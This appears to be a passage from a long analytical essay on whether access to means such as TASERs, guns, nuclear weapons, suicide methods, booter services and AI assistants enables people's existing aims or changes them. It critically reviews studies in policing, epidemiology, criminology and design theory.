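Force in this trial meant anything from handcuffing a suspect to using CS spray. Officers drew a TASER only nine times and fired it twice, so most of the additional force was probably of other kinds. Having the TASER seems to have changed encounters in which nobody used it, an effect that a study counting only uses of the device would have missed.

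The finding on assaults is much weaker. The force recorded six assaults on officers during TASER shifts and three during the others. If TASERs made no difference, nine assaults would still split at least this unevenly about half the time. The researchers argue that the doubling is significant because assaults on officers are rare, but that rarity also makes the counts small and unreliable. Benjamin (2020), in *Less than lethal weapons effect*, accepted the result as statistically significant but was unimpressed by its size, which he calculated from the published statistics as a *d* of 0.176. The raw counts imply an even smaller figure, about 0.07 if the nine assaults happened on nine different shifts. He still thought field experiments like this one were the way to find out whether the weapons effect is real.

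*Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, from the Police Federation of England and Wales, was more hostile. The Federation's vice chair, Ché Donald, said that nine assaults were far too few to support the conclusion, and that the City force, with fewer than 700 officers, is too unusual to represent the rest of the country. He added that officers with TASERs attend more dangerous incidents because they have TASERs, and that in 85% of incidents involving a TASER nationally, officers resolve the situation by aiming its red dot at the suspect without firing. The Federation wants every qualified officer who asks for a TASER to have one, so it had a motive to find fault. The red-dot figure is not relevant, because it describes what happens after an officer has drawn the weapon.

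The objection about dangerous incidents is more serious. If dispatchers sent the equipped officer to the most dangerous calls, that officer would use more force than an average officer on a shift without TASERs, and the 48% figure would be too high. The 19% figure could also be too high if unequipped colleagues went along to those calls. But the researchers chose the shifts at random, so shifts with and without TASERs should have had about the same number of dangerous calls, however dispatchers divided them among officers. The force-wide increase of 23% is therefore the most trustworthy of the three figures, though it comes from one small force.

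### Officers or suspects?

Either side could have started the extra trouble. Officers who feel protected might walk into confrontations they would otherwise have avoided or talked down. Suspects who see the weapon might feel threatened and resist. Ariel thinks the suspects reacted first and the officers responded, because complaints and injuries to suspects did not increase. Complaints fell from nine on shifts without TASERs to five on shifts with them. But fourteen complaints are nearly as weak a basis for a conclusion as nine assaults, and Ariel concedes that the trial does not show how anyone made their decisions.

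In experiments in *Weapons Make the Man (Larger)*, participants generally judged someone holding a gun to be taller than someone holding a tool, and often bigger and more muscular too. This perception could make a suspect more likely to fight or more likely to give up, so we can't tell from it which effect a TASER should have.

Sousa, Ready and Ault (2010), in *Impact of TASERs on Police Use-of-Force Decisions*, came closer to isolating the weapon's effect on officers. They randomly gave TASERs to some officers and put all of them through training scenarios with set levels of resistance. When a suspect resisted aggressively, officers with TASERs were less likely to use pepper spray or a baton. When the resistance was potentially lethal, they were less likely to fire their guns. They seem to have substituted the TASER for these weapons. When the suspect resisted only passively, having a TASER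 made no difference.

That result somewhat supports Ariel's explanation, because carrying a TASER did not make officers rougher when the scenario fixed what the suspect did. But officers in a training exercise know that someone is watching. They also cannot choose which encounters to enter, and confidence may matter most when officers make that choice on a real patrol.

A trial could separate the two explanations by giving some officers a visible TASER, some a hidden one and some none. Hiding the weapon should remove the extra force if it came from suspects' reactions, but not if it came from officers' confidence. Ariel recommended concealment, and the City police said they would explore changing the holster or position. The hidden TASER is the better comparison for AI, since the target of a fraud or a cyberattack usually cannot see what software the attacker has. If suspects' reactions explain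 the London result, we can learn little from it about people with AI.

### Gun owners from day to day

Buttrick, Heintzelman and colleagues, in *The world through gun sights*, studied 156 Americans who regularly carried a gun or kept one within easy reach. For two weeks in April and May 2020, the researchers texted the owners twice a day to ask what they were doing and feeling. They randomly assigned some owners, 91 in the final sample, to first answer whether their gun was accessible at that moment and why.

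Owners who had to think about their guns felt safer and more in control, scoring 5.73 on a seven-point scale against 5.32 for the other owners (*d* = 0.53). They also rated their lives as more meaningful, at 5.95 against 5.07 (*d* = 1.20). Selection is an unlikely explanation because the researchers assigned the reminder at random. But the safety result is uncertain, with an interval for *d* from 0.03 to 1.04, and the researchers had not preregistered the study. Someone who has just typed that they keep a gun for protection may feel obliged to say that it makes them feel safe.

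The reminded owners had their guns accessible about half the time. At those times they were more vigilant (2.38 against 2.16 on the same kind of scale) and more anxious (1.84 against 1.65), and they found their situation more chaotic (1.57 against 1.32), but they felt no less safe. Each owner was compared only with themselves, so lasting differences in temperament cannot explain these differences in feeling.

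Selection could still explain the result in another way, because the owners decided when to have their guns nearby and may have taken them along when they were nervous about where they were going. To check this, the researchers looked only at the 462 reports from people watching television at home. Anxiety and chaos were still higher when the gun was accessible, though the difference in vigilance was no longer significant. This makes it less likely that the result arose because armed owners had gone to more dangerous places. Some may still have fetched their guns because something at home, such as a noise, had made them anxious.

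The owners' explanations give more reason to doubt that the gun produced these feelings. Among owners who had deliberately kept the gun close or put it away, those who had it with them were more vigilant and saw more chaos. Among those who said the gun just happened to be next to them or in another room, the researchers found no significant differences. If the gun produced the feelings, it should have done so in both groups. Many replies were only a few words long, and Buttrick and colleagues treat this analysis as descriptive, but the pattern is what we would expect if worry led people to keep their guns close.

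The same researchers also ran a laboratory experiment that avoided this problem. Each student held a realistic pistol that could not fire, a metal weight and a friend's hand, in random order, while waiting for possible electric shocks. Among the 23 students from gun-owning households with usable heart recordings, the average gap between heartbeats was 772 milliseconds with the pistol and 763 with the weight, so their hearts beat about one beat per minute slower with the pistol. Students from other households showed the reverse. The researchers conclude that the pistol comforted people who had grown up with guns. But they had predicted that it would help most when a shock was possible, and it did not. Students' own ratings of pain and mood did not show the predicted pattern either.

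Feeling in control is related to Ajzen's perceived behavioural control, so a gun might make its owner readier to do something they already wanted to do. But the researchers asked about general feelings, not any particular act, and the study doesn't show that the owners planned anything different.

### Seeing guns while holding one

An armed person might also misread other people's intentions. In the gun-or-shoe experiment by Witt and colleagues, students generally took longer to respond to a shoe than to a gun, and holding the toy gun instead of the spatula slightly increased this delay. Colorado State University's *Wielding a gun makes a shooter perceive others as wielding a gun* (2020) puts the increase at about 8 milliseconds, while the paper itself gives 6, with an interval from 2 to 10. Accuracy shifted by about one percentage point. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 169 students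 and a more realistic airsoft gun, found a delay of 9 to 10 milliseconds.

Selection cannot explain these results, because every student used both objects and the researchers varied the order. But the effect may have nothing to do with the power to shoot. In Witt's original work, people holding a shoe were biased towards seeing shoes, which would make the gun result part of a general tendency to notice whatever matches the object in one's hand. Witt and colleagues want the shoe experiment repeated before anyone draws a conclusion. According to the university's release, 100,000 encounters between armed officers and unarmed people would produce 1,000 mistaken sightings of a gun. This estimate assumes that officers on the street make errors at the same rate as students who see a picture for less than a second.

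### Armed drivers and gun-show visitors

Surveys cover more ordinary behaviour but lack random assignment. *The Weapons Effect* summarises a survey by Hemenway, Vriniotis and Miller (2006) of more than 2,000 American drivers. Drivers with a gun in the car were more likely to make obscene gestures and to follow other cars aggressively. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for sex, age, region, how urban the area was and how often people drove.

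None of those factors measures temper. Hot-headed people may be more likely both to carry guns and to tailgate, and people who often get into arguments on the road may arm themselves as a result. Selection could therefore explain the whole difference. The driving-simulator experiment avoids this problem, but its drivers were only near a gun the experimenters had put there.

A survey of visitors to gun shows points the other way. Ridge, Hawk and McCombs (2022), in *Exposure to Firearms May Not Elicit Aggressive Reactions*, found that people with permits to carry concealed weapons scored lower on aggressive thoughts, and that target shooters scored lower on hostile emotion. They suggest that long exposure to guns weakens any effect they have. Selection explains the findings just as well, because calm and law-abiding people may be more likely to apply for a permit or to enjoy target shooting,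 and the survey did not follow anyone from before they first owned a gun. The findings weaken the case that years of carrying steadily make people more hostile, but neither survey can show what carrying a gun does to a given person.

### States with nuclear weapons

Political scientists ask a similar question about governments. Some argue that nuclear weapons embolden a state, usually meaning that they make it more aggressive. The theory of the nuclear revolution predicts nearly the opposite, because a country that nobody dares to invade has less reason to compete and can lose its motive for using force.

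The political scientist Mark Bell thinks "emboldenment" lumps together too many things, and in *Beyond Emboldenment* (2015) he divides the possible effects of acquiring nuclear weapons into six. A state may push harder for its existing aims (aggression) or take on wider ones (expansion). It may act against an ally's wishes (independence), strengthen its allies (bolstering) or defend the status quo more firmly (steadfastness). It may also settle for less in its disputes (compromise). In Bell's account, after Britain acquired the bomb it became more steadfast and more independent of the United States and did more to bolster junior allies, but it did not become more aggressive, expansionist or willing to compromise.

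The difference between aggression and expansion matters most for the question of intention. Aggression serves aims that the state already had, so it corresponds to enabling or activation. Expansion looks more like goal change. Bell's example of expansion, in the chapter *Nuclear Opportunism* (2021), is the United States, which after building the bomb kept troops in Europe semi-permanently and promised to defend a range of new allies. Yet he also writes that nuclear weapons "do not transform the preferences that states have" and only give them more freedom to pursue existing goals. The two claims are compatible only if the new commitments served older and more general goals, such as security. Whether an aim counts as new depends on how broadly one describes it, as with Owen's decision to use a script. Bell does allow for a deeper change, in which the bomb alters leaders' ideas of what their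 country is and what role it should play.

South Africa is Bell's most detailed case of aggression. *Apartheid and Aggression* describes a government fighting Soviet-armed guerrillas and Cuban troops in Angola. It wanted to strike harder but feared the Soviet Union would escalate. By late 1979 it had secretly built a nuclear device it could test. If the war went badly, it planned to tell Washington that it was about to test a bomb, hoping the Americans would step in to prevent the test. Bell lists three major operations in Angola in the three years before the device was ready and fourteen in the three years after, many of them much deeper inside the country. If Bell is right that the bomb caused this change, it is a case of activation, because the leaders already wanted to strike harder and the bomb made it look safe enough to try.

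But other things changed at about the same time. The cautious prime minister John Vorster gave way in 1978 to the more hawkish P. W. Botha, and the friendly white-minority government in neighbouring Rhodesia soon lost power. South Africa had also invaded Angola in 1975, before it had a bomb. In the decade after it acquired the device, its military disputes with other states rose only from 1.25 to 1.55 a year, or about three more in total, which could easily be chance. Former officials were generally unwilling to say that the bomb had made them more aggressive. Bell infers the link from their fear of escalation and their belief that the bomb would help to control it.

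Selection is a problem in studies of states too. Bell points out that the governments willing to bear the cost of a nuclear programme are likely to be those whose policies the weapons will affect most. A government may also build a bomb because it is already planning a bolder policy, in which case the plan explains both the bomb and the bolder behaviour that follows. Even a large effect on the few states that sought nuclear weapons would not show how the weapons would change the behaviour of a state that had never wanted them.

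Michael Cohen's reply, *The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons* (2016), argues that Bell's other categories are very hard to tell apart from aggression in practice. Unlike Bell, Cohen reads the British evidence as aggression with limited aims over the short term. His first point is strong, and Bell acknowledges that governments have reasons to present new ambitions as old ones. But they disagree mostly about how to classify what Britain did, and neither reading requires that Britain came to want something new.

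If a state gives up its nuclear weapons, behaviour that depended on them should change back. South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and voluntarily dismantled them. It dismantled them as a prelude to ending apartheid, when its government was also abandoning many of the aims the bomb had served, so any change in its behaviour might not have come from giving up the weapons.

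## When the means become easier or harder to get, do people's aims change?

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons by choice, but people more often lose access to something because a government bans it or a supplier changes it. Everyone then loses it at once, whatever they were planning, which makes it easier to see what effect the access had.

The best evidence of this kind concerns suicide, because researchers can separately count the people who think about it, attempt it and die by it. Suicidal thoughts are roughly wishes, while a plan or an attempt usually shows an intention, though sometimes a brief one. The effect of access to a means is enabling if it raises only the number of deaths, activation if it also leads more of the people with suicidal thoughts to make an attempt, and goal change if it leads more people to have those thoughts.

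### The British change of gas

In the early 1960s, British homes used a poisonous gas made from coal. Over the next decade, suppliers made it far less poisonous and moved to natural gas, for reasons other than preventing suicide. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by gas fell markedly among men and women of all ages as the gas became less poisonous. He concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced such a fall.

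People might have turned to other methods. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim and colleagues, 2021) collects figures that allow a rough check of this. The third row of the table, calculated from those figures, shows how far total suicides would have fallen if suicides by other methods had stayed the same.

| | England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | Scotland, 1962 to 1975 |
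|---|---|---|
| Fall in suicides by gas | 85% | 95% |
| Fall in all suicides | 33% | 10% |
| Fall in all suicides if other methods had not changed | 36% | 44% |
| Rise in suicides by other methods | 28% | 57% |

In England and Wales, suicides fell almost as much as they would have if nobody had switched. In Scotland, a rise in suicides by other methods cancelled most of the gain. (The last row comes from a separate analysis and does not fit the others exactly, especially for England and Wales.)

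The Scottish figures look like substitution, but suicides by other methods might have risen anyway. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that this happened in both Scotland and the Netherlands and hid the benefit of the safer gas. Unemployment could be part of the reason. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by methods other than gas closely tracked unemployment between 1955 and 1980 (a correlation of 0.88). But any two things that both increase over 25 years will correlate, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and probably largely indirect.

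Some people probably did switch methods. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* cites a reanalysis of the England and Wales figures that found substitution mainly among women and younger men. Accounts of the gas story tend to omit this. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* (2010), for example, says the British decline happened without any compensating increase, although Kreitman had reported that suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly so in some groups.

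### Later restrictions

Other countries also made their gas safer. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 earlier reviews, reports that suicides by gas fell in all 13 countries with usable figures. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not change in three.

In the better studies, national bans on the most dangerous pesticides cut pesticide suicides by 28% to 61% and all suicides by 7% to 45%. Sri Lanka's suicide rate halved after a series of bans. Suicides by other methods rose somewhat, but much less than pesticide suicides fell.

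Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and almost all the underlying studies compare a country before and after a change, when much else was changing too. The average effect on total suicides is also smaller than in the best cases. In the evaluations that Lim and colleagues collected, suicides by poisoning fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, but suicides overall fell by a median of only 0.09, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (2025). Results for overall suicides vary too widely for that median to show that the restrictions failed, but it does show that Britain and Sri Lanka are not typical.

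A fall in suicide deaths with no rise in deaths by other means tells us less about intention than it seems to. Someone who cannot get one means may attempt suicide by another and survive. That person had the same intention and did substitute, but death statistics do not count the attempt. The difference between deaths and attempts may matter in practice. *An Urgent Need* reports that suicide deaths in Western Samoa rose and fell with the availability of a particular pesticide, while suicide attempts did not. If so, access to the pesticide enabled more people to die by suicide without changing how many tried.

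It is unclear whether another British measure reduced attempts. After the government limited the pack size of a common painkiller in 1998, hospital admissions for self-poisoning with it fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies. Fewer people may have made an attempt, or the same number may have done themselves less harm and not needed a hospital.

### Homes with and without guns

American research on guns comes closer to separating thoughts, attempts and deaths. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) describes two ways a gun at home could raise the suicide rate. The instrumentality hypothesis is that the gun makes an attempt more likely to be fatal. The induction hypothesis is that it makes an attempt more likely to happen, because some people would not make one without it. These are close to enabling and activation, respectively. The Council also warned that guns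 and suicide could be linked even if neither hypothesis is true, for instance if some people buy a gun because they already intend to die.

*Handgun ownership and suicide in California* (Studdert, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of deaths, followed 26.3 million adults for up to twelve years. None had a record of owning a handgun at the start, and about 676,000 acquired one. After adjusting for age, ethnicity, neighbourhood and ownership of other guns, the study found that men who owned handguns died by suicide at 3.3 times the rate of men who did not. For women, the figure was 7.2 times.

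Suicides with guns accounted for the whole difference. Among men, owners had about 38 more gun suicides per 100,000 people a year than non-owners, and only about 3 fewer suicides by other methods. So very few of the additional deaths would otherwise have happened by another method. The rest could be attempts that people would have survived without a gun, attempts they would not have made without one, or the result of an earlier difference between people who buy handguns and people who don't.

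The timing of the deaths helps us assess the last possibility. The risk was highest just after purchase, and Studdert and colleagues accept that some of those buyers had already decided to end their lives. But 52% of the gun suicides among owners came more than a year after the first purchase, which is a long time to hold such an intention. The researchers also calculated that a hidden trait could explain the result away only if it multiplied the risk of suicide about sixfold and was about six times as common among owners.

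If guns made people want to die, or made them decide to, surveys should find more suicidal thoughts and plans among people who live with one. Older surveys found no such pattern. Miller, Barber and colleagues, in *Recent psychopathology, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts in households* (2009), analysed a national survey of 9,282 adults, about a third of whom had a gun at home. The two groups had similar rates of depression, anxiety and addiction. Suicidal thoughts and plans were, if anything, less common in homes with guns, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Attempts in the past year were more common in homes without guns. (The journal had to correct this last finding, and some copies of the abstract still state the reverse.)

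Betz, Barber and Miller's *Suicidal behavior and firearm access* (2011), a telephone survey of 9,483 people, also found that similar proportions of people with and without a gun at home reported suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts. Among those who had made a plan, the odds that it involved a gun were over seven times greater if they had one at home. This fits Bratman's account of partial plans, since the gun changed the means people planned to use but apparently not how many people made a plan.

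If suicide deaths differ between homes with and without guns but suicidal thoughts do not, goal change is an unlikely explanation, because having a gun does not seem to create the wish to die. If attempts do not differ either, activation also becomes less likely, and enabling is the main remaining explanation. A crisis that would have passed, or an attempt that the person would have survived, ends in death because there was a gun in the house. Studdert and colleagues note that most people who survive an attempt do not go on to die by suicide, so such a death would not have happened soon anyway.

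However, the evidence against activation is weaker than the evidence against goal change. Families may remove guns after someone has made an attempt, which would make attempts look rarer in homes with guns than they really are. *Mental illness, previous suicidality, and access to guns in the United States* (2008) found that people with a past attempt were less likely to have access to a gun. Surveys also cannot include anyone who has died. At the death rate of Californian handgun owners, a survey the size of Miller's would miss only one or two such people a year, probably too few to hide a large difference but enough to obscure a small one.

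Newer surveys contradict the older ones. *Assessment of Latent Subgroups With Suicidal Ideation and Suicidal Behavior* (Bryan, Bryan and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,773 American gun owners with 6,380 non-owners in the spring of 2020. In the previous year, 12.7% of owners had thought of killing themselves, compared with 8.9% of non-owners. The odds of having thought about a specific method were twice as high among owners, and the odds of having made an attempt were 3.75 times as high. The gap widens from thoughts to plans to attempts, which is the pattern that activation would produce.

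I would not put too much weight on this result, because it comes from an online panel in which 16% of the people invited took part, and 13% of those declined to say whether they owned a gun. The odds are also not adjusted for sex or veteran status, though owners were more often men and veterans. But the survey asked about personal ownership, which may be a better question than the one in older surveys, which asked about guns in the home. *Nonresponse to an item assessing firearm ownership* (2024) also found more suicidal thoughts among owners, and suggests that the kind of American who owns a gun may have changed. That would again be selection, not an effect of the gun. Settling the question would require asking the same people about suicidal thoughts before and after they acquired a gun.

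### Does opportunity make the thief?

The gas story interested criminologists because they had a similar disagreement about crime. If a town fits better locks, burglars might give up, or they might go to the next town. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a paper for the British Home Office, argued that opportunity is one of the causes of crime and does not merely affect where it happens. *Crime opportunity theory*, by Fennelly and Perry, lists Felson and Clarke's principles, the first of which is that opportunities play a role in causing all crime, including crimes that seem to come from deep motives. Opportunities are also highly specific, so an opportunity for one kind of theft may be useless for another. They cluster at particular times and places, they depend on people's everyday movements, and one crime can create the opportunity for the next.

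Clarke later explained how to test the claim. Reducing opportunity should reduce crime without moving it elsewhere if opportunity is a cause, but should just move the crime if opportunity only determines when and where people offend. This is the substitution test again, and it is more informative for crime than for suicide, because a burglar who fails at one house and tries another usually leaves evidence of both attempts.

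Even so, passing Clarke's test doesn't distinguish activation from goal change. Suppose a man who is short of money sees that every window on the street is shut, and goes home. The town has one fewer burglary, and no other house is burgled instead. He still wants the money and might still like to steal it. With an open window he might have gone ahead, which would have been activation. The test would give the same result if he had never thought of stealing until he saw an open window, which would be nearer to goal change.

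The psychologist Richard Wortley thought that the opportunity theorists had neglected the second possibility. In a series of papers from 1996 on, he argued that their approach assumes someone who is already motivated, or at least wavering, whereas the motive may itself come from the situation. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, set out his argument in detail before replying to it. Wortley called the features of a situation that bring on a crime "precipitators", and sorted them into four kinds:

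- Prompts bring an act to mind, as when a person sees someone else shoplifting and copies them.
- Pressures come from other people, such as a boss who tells an employee to falsify the accounts.
- Permissions weaken a moral rule, for example by letting a thief reason that the shop is insured.
- Provocations, such as crowding, noise or equipment that keeps failing, make people angry or tense.

Prompts resemble the way a tool primes its user or makes them notice an option. Permissions resemble making an act feel less wrong, and pressures include persuasion. Wortley placed these three, along with provocations, before the point at which a person weighs the pros and cons. First the situation readies a person to offend, and then the opportunity determines whether they go through with it. A town that only fits locks therefore acts at the second stage, and conspicuous, annoying locks may even add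 a provocation at the first.

Cornish and Clarke conceded much of this. They agreed that precipitators exist, that some crime prevention techniques already work on them, and that heavy-handed security can backfire. They expanded Clarke's list of 16 techniques to 25, partly to take account of Wortley's concerns. They also admitted that the motivated offender was a simplification, adopted because it was good enough for practical purposes.

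But they denied that situations usually supply the motive. In their view, a person's readiness to offend comes mostly from their background, routines, lifestyle and earlier choices, and develops long before they reach the scene. The offender then chooses crime as a means to something they already want, such as money or status. They argued that Wortley's account rests on restrictive assumptions that do not hold for most crimes, motives or situations, though it might fit particular settings and offenders.

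So the dispute is largely about how common each case is, and the two sides can classify the same case differently. One of Wortley's examples of a prompt is an open window, which signals that a burglary may be feasible, but Cornish and Clarke could reasonably call the window an opportunity. Comparing the number of burglaries before and after everyone shuts their windows would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect burglaries to fall.

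Two kinds of evidence would help. One is a record of what people wanted before they encountered the situation, which the Supreme Court also found it needed in *Jacobson*. The other is a comparison, for the same crime, of how much substitution follows removing a precipitator and how much follows blocking an opportunity. Wortley expected less substitution after removing a precipitator, because someone who never came to want the crime has no reason to look for another way to commit it.

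### Attacks for hire

Cybercrime provides a rough version of this comparison. Well before generative AI, websites called booters let anyone pay to knock a person or a website offline by flooding the connection with traffic. A subscription cost a few tens of dollars a month and required no technical skill. Like the AI systems that some novice hackers have used since, booters supplied an ability that most of their users lacked.

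*Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017), a report by Britain's National Crime Agency, describes how young people get involved in cybercrime, drawing on interviews with offenders and people on the fringes of offending. The average suspect in the agency's cybercrime cases in 2015 was 17. Many had started on forums about cheating in or modifying video games, then moved to hacking forums, where cheap tools came with step-by-step instructions. They often cared more about meeting a challenge and impressing their friends online than about money.

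On this account, the boys often seem to have developed the aim of attacking others along the way, since a boy who wants to cheat at a game does not yet want to attack anyone. This is the best case for goal change in the evidence on access to means. Most of the change seems to have come from the other people on the forums, though, and the booter only made the first attack easy. Cornish and Clarke could also answer that these boys wanted status all along and found a new way to get it. We can't tell from the interviews which reading is right, because offenders were describing their motives after the fact, and nobody interviewed a matching group who had used the same forums and never attacked anyone.

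Crackdowns on booters provide stronger evidence. Ben Collier and colleagues studied five years of attack data in *Booting the Booters* (2019). Attacks fell only briefly when police took down a single booter, but stayed down longer after broader disruptions. After the site Hack Forums closed its market for booters in 2016, attacks worldwide were lower for 13 weeks. After the FBI seized a group of booter sites in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

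During those weeks, many customers evidently did not launch their attacks another way. They depended on the service, so at least some were entrants. The later recovery suggests that they still wanted to knock their rivals offline and came back when they could buy attacks again. That fits activation better than goal change, but it is not conclusive. The data count attacks, not people, so a few heavy users for whom the booter was only enabling could have produced the same curve by waiting for a replacement service.

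From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency also paid for search adverts warning people in Britain who looked for booters that booter attacks are illegal. The booters stayed open and cost the same. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The comparison only works if British users mostly attack people in Britain, which is plausible for quarrels between gamers but not certain.

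If the adverts caused the difference, many people who searched for a booter had not firmly decided to use one, since they could still have bought an attack within minutes and chose not to. Under Ajzen's theory, the adverts would have worked by changing attitudes and social norms, because they did not change perceived control over the attack.

The contrast between adverts and takedowns is consistent with both Wortley's account and Cornish and Clarke's. The adverts removed an excuse ("I didn't know it was illegal") and seem to have worked without driving people to another method, which fits Wortley. But they also warned people that they might get into trouble, which is how Cornish and Clarke would deter someone who already wanted to attack. Their account also fits the recovery in attacks after the takedowns, which happened partly because new booters restored the opportunity. A survey of what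 people who saw the adverts had wanted before they searched would have distinguished the two explanations.

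## Can a tool suggest a goal to the person who has it?

An open window might prompt a passer-by to commit burglary or only give him the opportunity, but either way he has to notice that it offers a way in. Psychologists call what he notices an affordance, a possibility for action that an object or environment offers a particular person. Designers and philosophers have used the idea to explain how objects steer the people who use them, and some philosophers think a tool can change what its user wants.

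### What an object offers and what it signals

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" and developed the idea most fully in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler, so an affordance depends on both the object and the person. It exists even when nobody notices it.

Gibson kept affordances separate from wishes. An earlier psychologist, Kurt Koffka, had written that a postbox attracts people only while they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords posting letters, and that people's needs affect only whether they pay attention to it. So an affordance, in Gibson's sense, does not give anyone a goal.

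Donald Norman brought the concept of affordance into design with *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), focusing on what users can see. A plain glass door lets people through, but a visitor may not know which side to push. A flat metal plate on that side shows them. Designers began using "affordance" for both the possible action and the visible clue, so Norman later introduced the word "signifier" for the clue.

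The difference between affordances (what a person can do with a tool) and signifiers (cues about what the tool can do) matters for intentions because people plan around the possibilities they know about. Two people with similar skills and the same AI system have much the same affordances, but one may have seen a demonstration that the other missed. Signifiers can also mislead, as when an advert exaggerates what a tool can do.

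### Six ways an object can affect an action

In *How Artifacts Afford*, the sociologist Jenny Davis asks how an object affords an action, for whom and under what circumstances. Asking only whether it does isn't very informative, since an open gate and a fence that takes effort to climb both afford passage. She answers "how" with six mechanisms, which the table illustrates with driving. Their names are metaphors, since a car does not want anything.

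| Mechanism | Effect on the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Suggests it, but the user can ignore the suggestion | A dashboard light reminds the driver to fasten the seat belt |
| Demand | Makes it a condition of using the object | The car will not start until the driver fastens the belt |
| Encourage | Makes it easier | A powerful engine makes it easy to speed |
| Discourage | Makes it harder or less pleasant | A speed bump jolts anyone who drives over it fast |
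| Refuse | Rules it out | A limiter keeps the car below a set speed |
| Allow | Leaves it open without pushing either way | The radio plays whichever station the driver picks |

In a 2016 article, Davis and James Chouinard sorted the mechanisms by where the action starts. Requests and demands come from the object. Encouragement, discouragement and refusal are responses to something the user is already trying to do, and allowing can be either. A tool that only encourages or refuses is therefore acting on an aim the user already had. To find a tool that supplies the aim, we should look mainly at requests and demands.

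"For whom" and "under what circumstances" depend on three conditions, which Davis discusses in *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (Laddapong, 2021). They are perception (whether the person knows what the object can do), dexterity (whether they have the skill to use it) and cultural and institutional legitimacy (whether other people accept that use and the rules allow it). Dexterity resembles perceived control in Ajzen's theory, and legitimacy resembles the subjective norm, though Davis is describing the person's real situation as well as their beliefs about it.

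### Applying the scheme to a chat assistant

Suppose a chat assistant opens with an empty text box. Users can type almost anything, but they must put a request into words before anything happens, and they see very few clues about what the assistant can do. Owen, the warehouse clerk who cannot program, has gained hundreds of affordances in Gibson's sense, but the screen shows him hardly any of them. He would have to think of sabotage himself, so an empty box fits enabling and activation much better than goal change. Writing a request could still affect him, because he would have to turn a vague grudge into a specific instruction. We can't tell from the design alone whether this would strengthen the grudge or make him reconsider.

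Suggested prompts are requests in Davis's sense. A button labelled "Write a business plan" names a goal that the user may not have had, and accepting it takes one click. This is the noticing route, which can lead to goal change. An assistant may also suggest a larger version of the user's existing aim by ending its answer with a next step, such as turning a finished essay into a book proposal. Companies have good reason to suggest only harmless things, so this mechanism probably affects ambition more than crime.

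An assistant's refusal comes after the user has stated an aim. If the assistant declines to write malicious code, in Davis's scheme this is refusal when the user has no way around it, and closer to discouragement when the user can rephrase the request or open another assistant. Either way, the user may want the code as much as before, unless the reply gives them a reason to reconsider. A refusal can also act as a signifier, since some users will take it to mean that the assistant could have done the task.

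In agent mode, the assistant carries out a many-step task by itself, such as browsing websites, running code and sending email. This encourages long projects, because the user no longer has to do each step. Bratman describes a planner who settles on an end and works out the means later. A user of agent mode can leave the means to the software, so a half-committed person has fewer occasions to stop. Giving a vague instruction may also ease their scruples, a possibility that experiments on delegated cheating have tested. But agent mode may require access to the user's email or bank account, which would put some people off.

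Davis's three conditions help explain why the same assistant might affect two people differently. Owen may not know that agent mode exists, or how to describe the firm's computer system to it. If he used the assistant at work, his employer's rules might also make him hesitate. These are reasonable guesses about how the interface would work, but we can't estimate the size of the effects from the conditions alone.

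### Does a gun give its owner a new aim?

Philosophers have mostly used guns as the example when arguing about whether tools change people's goals. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1999) starts from two slogans. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, meaning that carrying a gun turns an angry but law-abiding citizen into a criminal. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, meaning that the gun is a neutral carrier of its owner's will and only speeds up a killing that would have happened anyway. Latour admits that he is caricaturing both sides.

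*Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) discusses a defence of neutrality by the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who argues that tools contain no moral values because we can't identify any by examining them. Heyndels replies that nobody can properly describe an artefact without saying what its makers intended it to do, and that researchers can establish those intentions as they would other facts. For example, the spikes on some city benches are there to keep homeless people from lying down. Heyndels's reply is convincing, but it does not settle whether tools change people's aims, because a tool could embody no values and still affect what its owner decides to do.

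Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, examines a version of neutrality closer to our question, which holds that an invention can have bad consequences overall only if people have condemnable preferences or don't know what they are doing. The argument for it is that an invention does almost nothing until someone uses it, and anyone who knowingly uses it to bring about a bad result must have wanted that result.

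Morrow objects that inventions change people's choices by changing costs, even when their preferences stay the same. He imagines Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. She could see a Broadway show or a local one. Let *B* be the value she places on the Broadway show, *C* the value of the local show and *t* the cost to her of each hour of travel. The round trip takes six hours, so she chooses Broadway only if *B* − 6*t* is greater than *C*. A new high-speed train cuts the round trip to two hours, so now she goes if *B* − 2*t* is greater than *C*. The train changes her choice only if *B* − *C* lies between 2*t* and 6*t*.

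Iris wants exactly what she wanted before, so this is activation without goal change. The formula also shows that the entrants, the people who go only because of the train, have a moderate preference for Broadway. People with a very strong preference were already going, and people with a weak one still stay at home. The same should hold for harmful acts.

In Morrow's view, this is how ordinary people come to do harm. A tool can make it more rewarding to stop cooperating with others, or put a short-term temptation within reach of people who care too little about the future. He adds that a tool can affect people who don't have it. When large farms bought mechanical tomato harvesters, the price of tomatoes fell, and growing them became less worthwhile for small farmers who picked by hand.

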